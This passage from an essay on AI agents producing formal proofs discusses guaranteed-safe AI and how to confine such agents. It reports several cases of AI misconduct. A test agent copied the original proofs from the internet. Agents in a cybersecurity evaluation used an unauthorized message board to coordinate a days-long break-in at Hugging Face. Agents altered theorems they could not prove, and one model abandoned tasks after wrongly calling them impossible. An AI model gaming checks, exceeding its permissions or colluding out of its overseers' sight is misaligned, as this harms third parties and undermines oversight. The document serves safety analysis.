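**Exotic four-dimensional spheres.** In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof uses a different method from the lead paper. The lead paper distinguishes the spaces using Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof counts solutions of certain "monopole" equations. The Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, which is enough to refute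 the conjecture. It doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many such spaces.

The lead paper builds on "lasagna modules", which the mathematician and Lean developer Kim Morrison helped to define. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) shares the start of a blueprint for formalizing the paper's argument and invites people to have their AIs work on it. Formalization follows discovery even more clearly here, since work on a Lean version began after the argument was released.

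Lean has played a larger part in discovering smaller results. AlphaProof Nexus searched for its Erdős proofs directly in Lean. OpenProver, by Kripner and Straka, looks for a proof in ordinary language and then formalizes it, but its planner can have Lean check an intermediate result at any time. Avigad and colleagues hope that AI systems will generally work this way, using Lean to discard bad reasoning as it appears. They think this will require a much larger library, because agents can't quickly check a step whose basic definitions don't yet exist in Lean.

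For now, the largest discoveries provide better evidence about long informal searches than about long formal ones. The formal part can be much shorter than the informal search, and for Navier–Stokes it took 17 hours.

### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment separates the effect of how long each agent works from the effect of how much work is done in total. Researchers could test this by giving teams of agents the same model, project and total number of tokens, but varying how long each agent can work before a fresh one replaces it. The limits might be 50,000, 200,000 and one million tokens, with no limit for one team. Each new agent would inherit its predecessor's files but not its conversation, and the limit would have to apply to planners as well as provers.

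Half the teams would receive a complete plan that people had checked, and the other half would make their own. If the short-lived agents did as well as the others in both halves, no agent would need to stay coherent for long. If they fell behind only when they had to make their own plan, long coherence would matter for planning but not for proving. If every team did far better with the checked plan, the main bottleneck would be choosing subgoals rather than endurance.

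Short-lived agents would be at a disadvantage because each new one has to read about the project. If that takes 20,000 tokens, an agent with a limit of 50,000 has only 60% of them left for new work, while an agent with a limit of a million has 98%. The token total should include this reading, since replacing agents requires it. Researchers could also keep the total fixed and vary how many agents work at once, to find out whether the project itself has to last for days.

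The experiment needs projects large enough for a bad early choice to cause trouble later. The projects in LeanMarathon's three successful runs would be suitable, and those runs cost $1,070 in total. Four limits with two kinds of plan make eight conditions, so running all three projects five times in each condition would cost about $43,000. *AutoformBench* spent almost three times as much on its main comparison of models.

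## What this autonomy means for safety

People can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and several plans for safe AI rely on this. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even a hostile AI can't prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs whatever its aims are. They want powerful machines, from computer chips to drones and DNA synthesizers, to run only programs that come with a proof of their safety.

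Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general design that covers such plans. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the colleagues.) It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

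For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would describe the vehicle, other road users and the weather, and the verifier would show that the car follows the rules in every situation the model allows. While the car drives, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system would take over if they don't. The xv6 proof has the same three parts on a smaller scale. Its world model is the description of the processor and its devices, its specification is the theorem about console output, and its verifier is Rocq.

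The real world may be too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also account for uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Even with a flawless proof, this guarantee can be weak. When ε is one in 10,000, it is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

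People do not have to be able to read a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, giving a formal proof 9 and reserving 10 for proofs short enough for people to follow. They consider 9 sufficient because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof of any length.

In 2023 the main obstacle was labour. Tegmark and Omohundro thought writing the code and proving it correct were the hard steps, and they cited the "gargantuan effort" behind the verified seL4 system as an example. Agents have since greatly reduced that effort, as the xv6 project showed. People kept control of the specification in that project, as Tegmark and Omohundro had recommended.

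### What a proof check leaves out

In the guaranteed-safe design, an AI system's output has to pass the verifier before it can affect the world. In the largest proof projects, however, an agent can run commands, contact websites and start other agents with immediate effect, and the proof assistant checks only the files the agent produces. A proof can be valid even if the agent that wrote it also copied private data or left a program running on the server.

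This matters more because one-shot provers, which only write text, are far too weak to produce the same proofs. Large projects seem to need a system that plans its own work for a long time, even if no single agent lasts for days. Dividing the work among short-lived agents doesn't solve the safety problem, because together they can have as much access to the machine as one long-lived agent.

*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a harmless example. It tested coding agents by removing parts of finished correctness proofs for Rust programs and asking the agents to fill the gaps. In 11 attempts during a preliminary round, GPT-6 Sol, which had internet access, downloaded the original project and copied the missing proofs. The finished files would have passed a check, because the proofs were valid and the programs and their specifications were unchanged. Silva and colleagues discarded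 the round because the copying had spoiled the test.

Reading everything that agents do is not practical on a large project. The xv6 agents made 501,905 tool calls. At ten seconds each, a reviewer would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to read them all, while the project took less than 15 weeks. Software can monitor the calls instead, but people then have to rely on the monitor without the certainty of a proof.

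Proving that the proving agent itself behaves safely would require a world model of the computer, its network and everything else the agent can reach, and probably another agent to write the proof. That second agent would need its own safety proof, so the chain has to end with a system that people secure by means other than proof. This difficulty doesn't refute the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which leaves open which containment methods to use. But although the proposal removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, it still requires containing the AI that writes them.

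### Confining a proof agent

Proof agents are easier to confine than most other agents because they need only files, a library, a compiler and some way to run the model. An agent that answers customers or makes purchases has to reach the outside world.

Dalrymple and colleagues imagined a very narrow AI prover that would interact only with a theorem prover and would be allowed only to add facts to a formal library. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and would never learn to communicate with people about anything else. They argue that these restrictions would limit its potential to seek power.

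Most of the leading systems of 2026 run on general-purpose models with extensive knowledge of networks, security and people. Specialist provers such as AIProver are narrower, but they are much weaker without a general model to plan the work. For now, anyone who wants the strongest results has to confine a model that has this broader knowledge.

After discarding their first round, Silva and colleagues started each attempt in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the agent had no memory of earlier attempts. The container could connect only to the service that ran the model, and the original proofs and grading data stayed outside it. Each attempt ended after four hours or when it had cost $5, whichever came first.

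The confined agents still did well. Silva and colleagues arranged the tasks for each program or theorem in levels, from proving one missing lemma to proving the main result without any of the original lemmas. A function that checks whether a list is in order, for example, has 17 helper lemmas and 24 levels. GPT-6 Sol solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets. It could reliably solve only 35% of all levels, because its eight failures were on long proofs, which account for most of the levels.

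Sol also seems to have worked out its own proofs. In 200 solved tasks where the original lemmas were hidden, it restated one or more of those lemmas only 15% of the time. We can't tell how much the lack of internet access hurt its results, because Silva and colleagues discarded the only round with access.

Outside material added little in the Putnam and OEIS experiments, which suggests that systems often lose little by working without it. When a project needs such material, people can copy it in beforehand, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem.

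Google DeepMind's quantum-program project protected its results better than the outside systems its agents could reach. Shirobokov and colleagues graded the results in a separate sandbox but let the agents call any external tools during the search, including remote computing clusters. They allowed this because finding a better quantum program can require simulations and numerical optimization as well as proofs. Fully confining the agents would have meant moving those tools inside the sandbox.

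Agents on different teams also shared a wiki and met on a forum every four hours, where they proposed ideas and criticized each other's claims. No claim counted as a result until the verifier had accepted a proof of it. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, machine-checked verification makes such open collaboration safe. This is true of the results, because a bad idea from another team can't turn a false theorem into a proved one, but it doesn't address what else agents might arrange with each other.

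Individual users often take fewer precautions. In Armstrong's "yolo mode" prompt, one agent starts another that runs commands without asking permission. Approving every command by hand would defeat the purpose of leaving agents to work overnight. He also suggests letting an agent set up the server sessions.

An agent in a sealed container can run any command without asking permission, because the command can affect only the container. The main exception is the agent's connection to its model, which usually runs on a company's servers. People can avoid that connection by running an open-weight prover, such as Leanstral, on their own hardware.

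However, containers can have flaws, and the models that write proofs are also good at finding flaws in software. The proof also has to leave the container eventually. People can check a proof of a mathematical theorem in another sealed machine and take away little more than whether it is valid. But if the proof comes with a program that people intend to run, the program can do anything the specification doesn't forbid. For example, a kernel could satisfy the xv6 theorem and still reveal one user's secrets to another.

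This makes it risky to let the same agent write both the program and its proof, even though that can make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly kept the human-written code, which also gave the agents less opportunity to add unwanted behaviour.

### Does persistence in proof carry over to other work?

A container restricts a model only while the model is running inside it. Companies offer the same general models for programming, research and office work, often with internet access. If a model that can pursue a proof for days can pursue other goals just as persistently, confining it during proof work removes only a small part of the risk.

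Autonomy in formal proof probably carries over to other work to some extent. Agents use many of the same skills for proof as for other software work, such as reading files, searching a project, repairing errors and leaving notes for later. Claude could work on a formalization for weeks without being trained specifically as a prover. METR's time horizons, which express the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert would need, also show rapid progress outside formal proof, mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

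In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast seemed much too conservative.

These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Much stronger models have come out since March. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are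 getting harder to measure".

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same multiple is stronger evidence of growing ability in the range of hours than in the range of minutes.

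A run can also last much longer than the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the CertiCoq compiler proof for about eight times its estimated horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could easily divide them up. By the same rule, proving the theorem cards behind Fermat's Last Theorem would count as many short tasks if someone had supplied the cards. But the agents also decided which cards the proof needed, which was a much longer task.

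Agents have also sustained coordinated work outside proof engineering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack lasting several days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

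The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR found less evidence that they aimed to steal the answers. This resembles agents changing a theorem they can't prove, since in both cases agents seem to have gone beyond their instructions to do well on a task. The consequences were much more serious here because these agents could reach a real company's computers.

The agents in the incident also worked together much as agents do in the large proof projects. Fermat's agents coordinated through theorem cards, and the quantum-program teams used a forum. Those channels were part of the design, while the OpenAI agents found their own. The incident shows that agents can sustain a joint project without a proof assistant to guide them. But the cybersecurity agents were supposed to look for ways to break into systems and proof agents are not, so it doesn't show that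 a proof agent would behave as they did.

### The case for a narrower skill

Persistence may help an agent more in formal proof than in most other work, because Lean checks each step within seconds or minutes and the agent can keep every lemma it has proved. Feedback elsewhere is usually slower and less certain. A researcher may need months to learn that a question was badly chosen, and no program can verify that a business plan is correct.

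METR's tasks share some of this advantage because they have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than most real work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on this messier kind of work. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. No model, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which is almost the opposite of how agents behave when Lean rejects a proof.

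Some models also give up early even when they have exact feedback. Silva and colleagues told their agents to keep working until the environment stopped them. GPT-6 Sol mostly did, and 88 of its 107 failed attempts ended when the budget ran out. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, ended 101 of its 126 failed attempts itself. In 44 of these, it stopped in the middle of a plan without giving a reason. In another 17, it decided that the task was impossible as stated, although people had already proved every missing lemma. Luna solved the same level on another try in 6 of those 17 cases.

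This makes it less likely that persistence is a general trait that comes with the ability to write proofs. It depends on the model and the task, and often on a harness that prompts the agent to continue. But this is only limited reassurance, because other kinds of work also give clear feedback. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails quickly, and the attacker can build on each success. If exact feedback keeps agents going, cybersecurity should be one of the first fields to show the same persistence, and the Hugging Face incident is consistent with this.

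The evidence therefore supports the idea that this autonomy carries over to tasks where an agent can tell whether it is making progress. It is much weaker for tasks that depend on judgement, such as choosing a research question or running an organization. But Epoch's results come from particular models and harnesses, and better harnesses or the next generation of models could change them.

### Which precautions follow

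Someone who expects persistence to carry over widely to other tasks should treat a proof agent like any other capable agent. Its container should have no passwords or private data, and no network connection except the one to the model. The operator can load papers and libraries before the run starts. The final check should run on a separate machine that the agent has never been able to change.

Limiting an agent's spending isn't enough to limit how much it does unsupervised. The $5 limit stopped many of Sol's attempts after about 18 minutes of reasoning, but none of Luna's reached it, because Luna's tokens cost about an eighteenth as much. On the 44 levels where a Sol attempt had run out of money, Luna typically worked for 79 minutes and spent $0.73. As prices fall, the same budget pays for more unsupervised work, so people should also limit an agent's time and the number of commands it can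 run.

Communication between agents needs particular care. Large proof projects rely on shared records, so isolating the agents completely would make the work much harder. Developers can instead route all messages through one logged channel. Proof agents mostly need to exchange formal statements and proofs, which software can check. Their notes in ordinary language are harder to monitor and deserve more attention. Developers should also test whether agents can find another way to communicate, since the agents in the July incident were supposed to have none.

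On this view, the company that runs the model needs similar controls on the model's other work. A well-confined proof project offers little reassurance if the same model can run for days elsewhere with broad permissions.

If persistence depends on exact feedback, the strictest controls can be concentrated where agents get such feedback, including proof, security testing and any programming task with automatic scores. Agents that write reports or plan research could have lighter limits on how long they run, with people reviewing their conclusions. The controls on proof agents would be much the same either way. Confinement seems to hinder them little, so people can adopt it before settling whether persistence depends on exact feedback.

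The narrower view is less encouraging for guaranteed-safe AI. A verifier can use exact feedback, but no checker can confirm that a world model includes everything important or that a specification expresses what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI will help with both by writing world models as programs, suggesting specifications and looking for cases where two specifications conflict. If AI systems keep their first attempt when no feedback shows it is wrong, their world models and specifications will often be incomplete, as many of the specifications in the SWE-PROOF tests were.

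Human experts would then have to do much of this work or check it closely. A world model of traffic or medicine would also be far larger than the one behind the xv6 theorem. Agents could prove theorems faster than people could decide which theorems would make a system safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion to start with well-defined problems fits here, because it is much easier to state that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials than to state that an AI system will never harm anyone.
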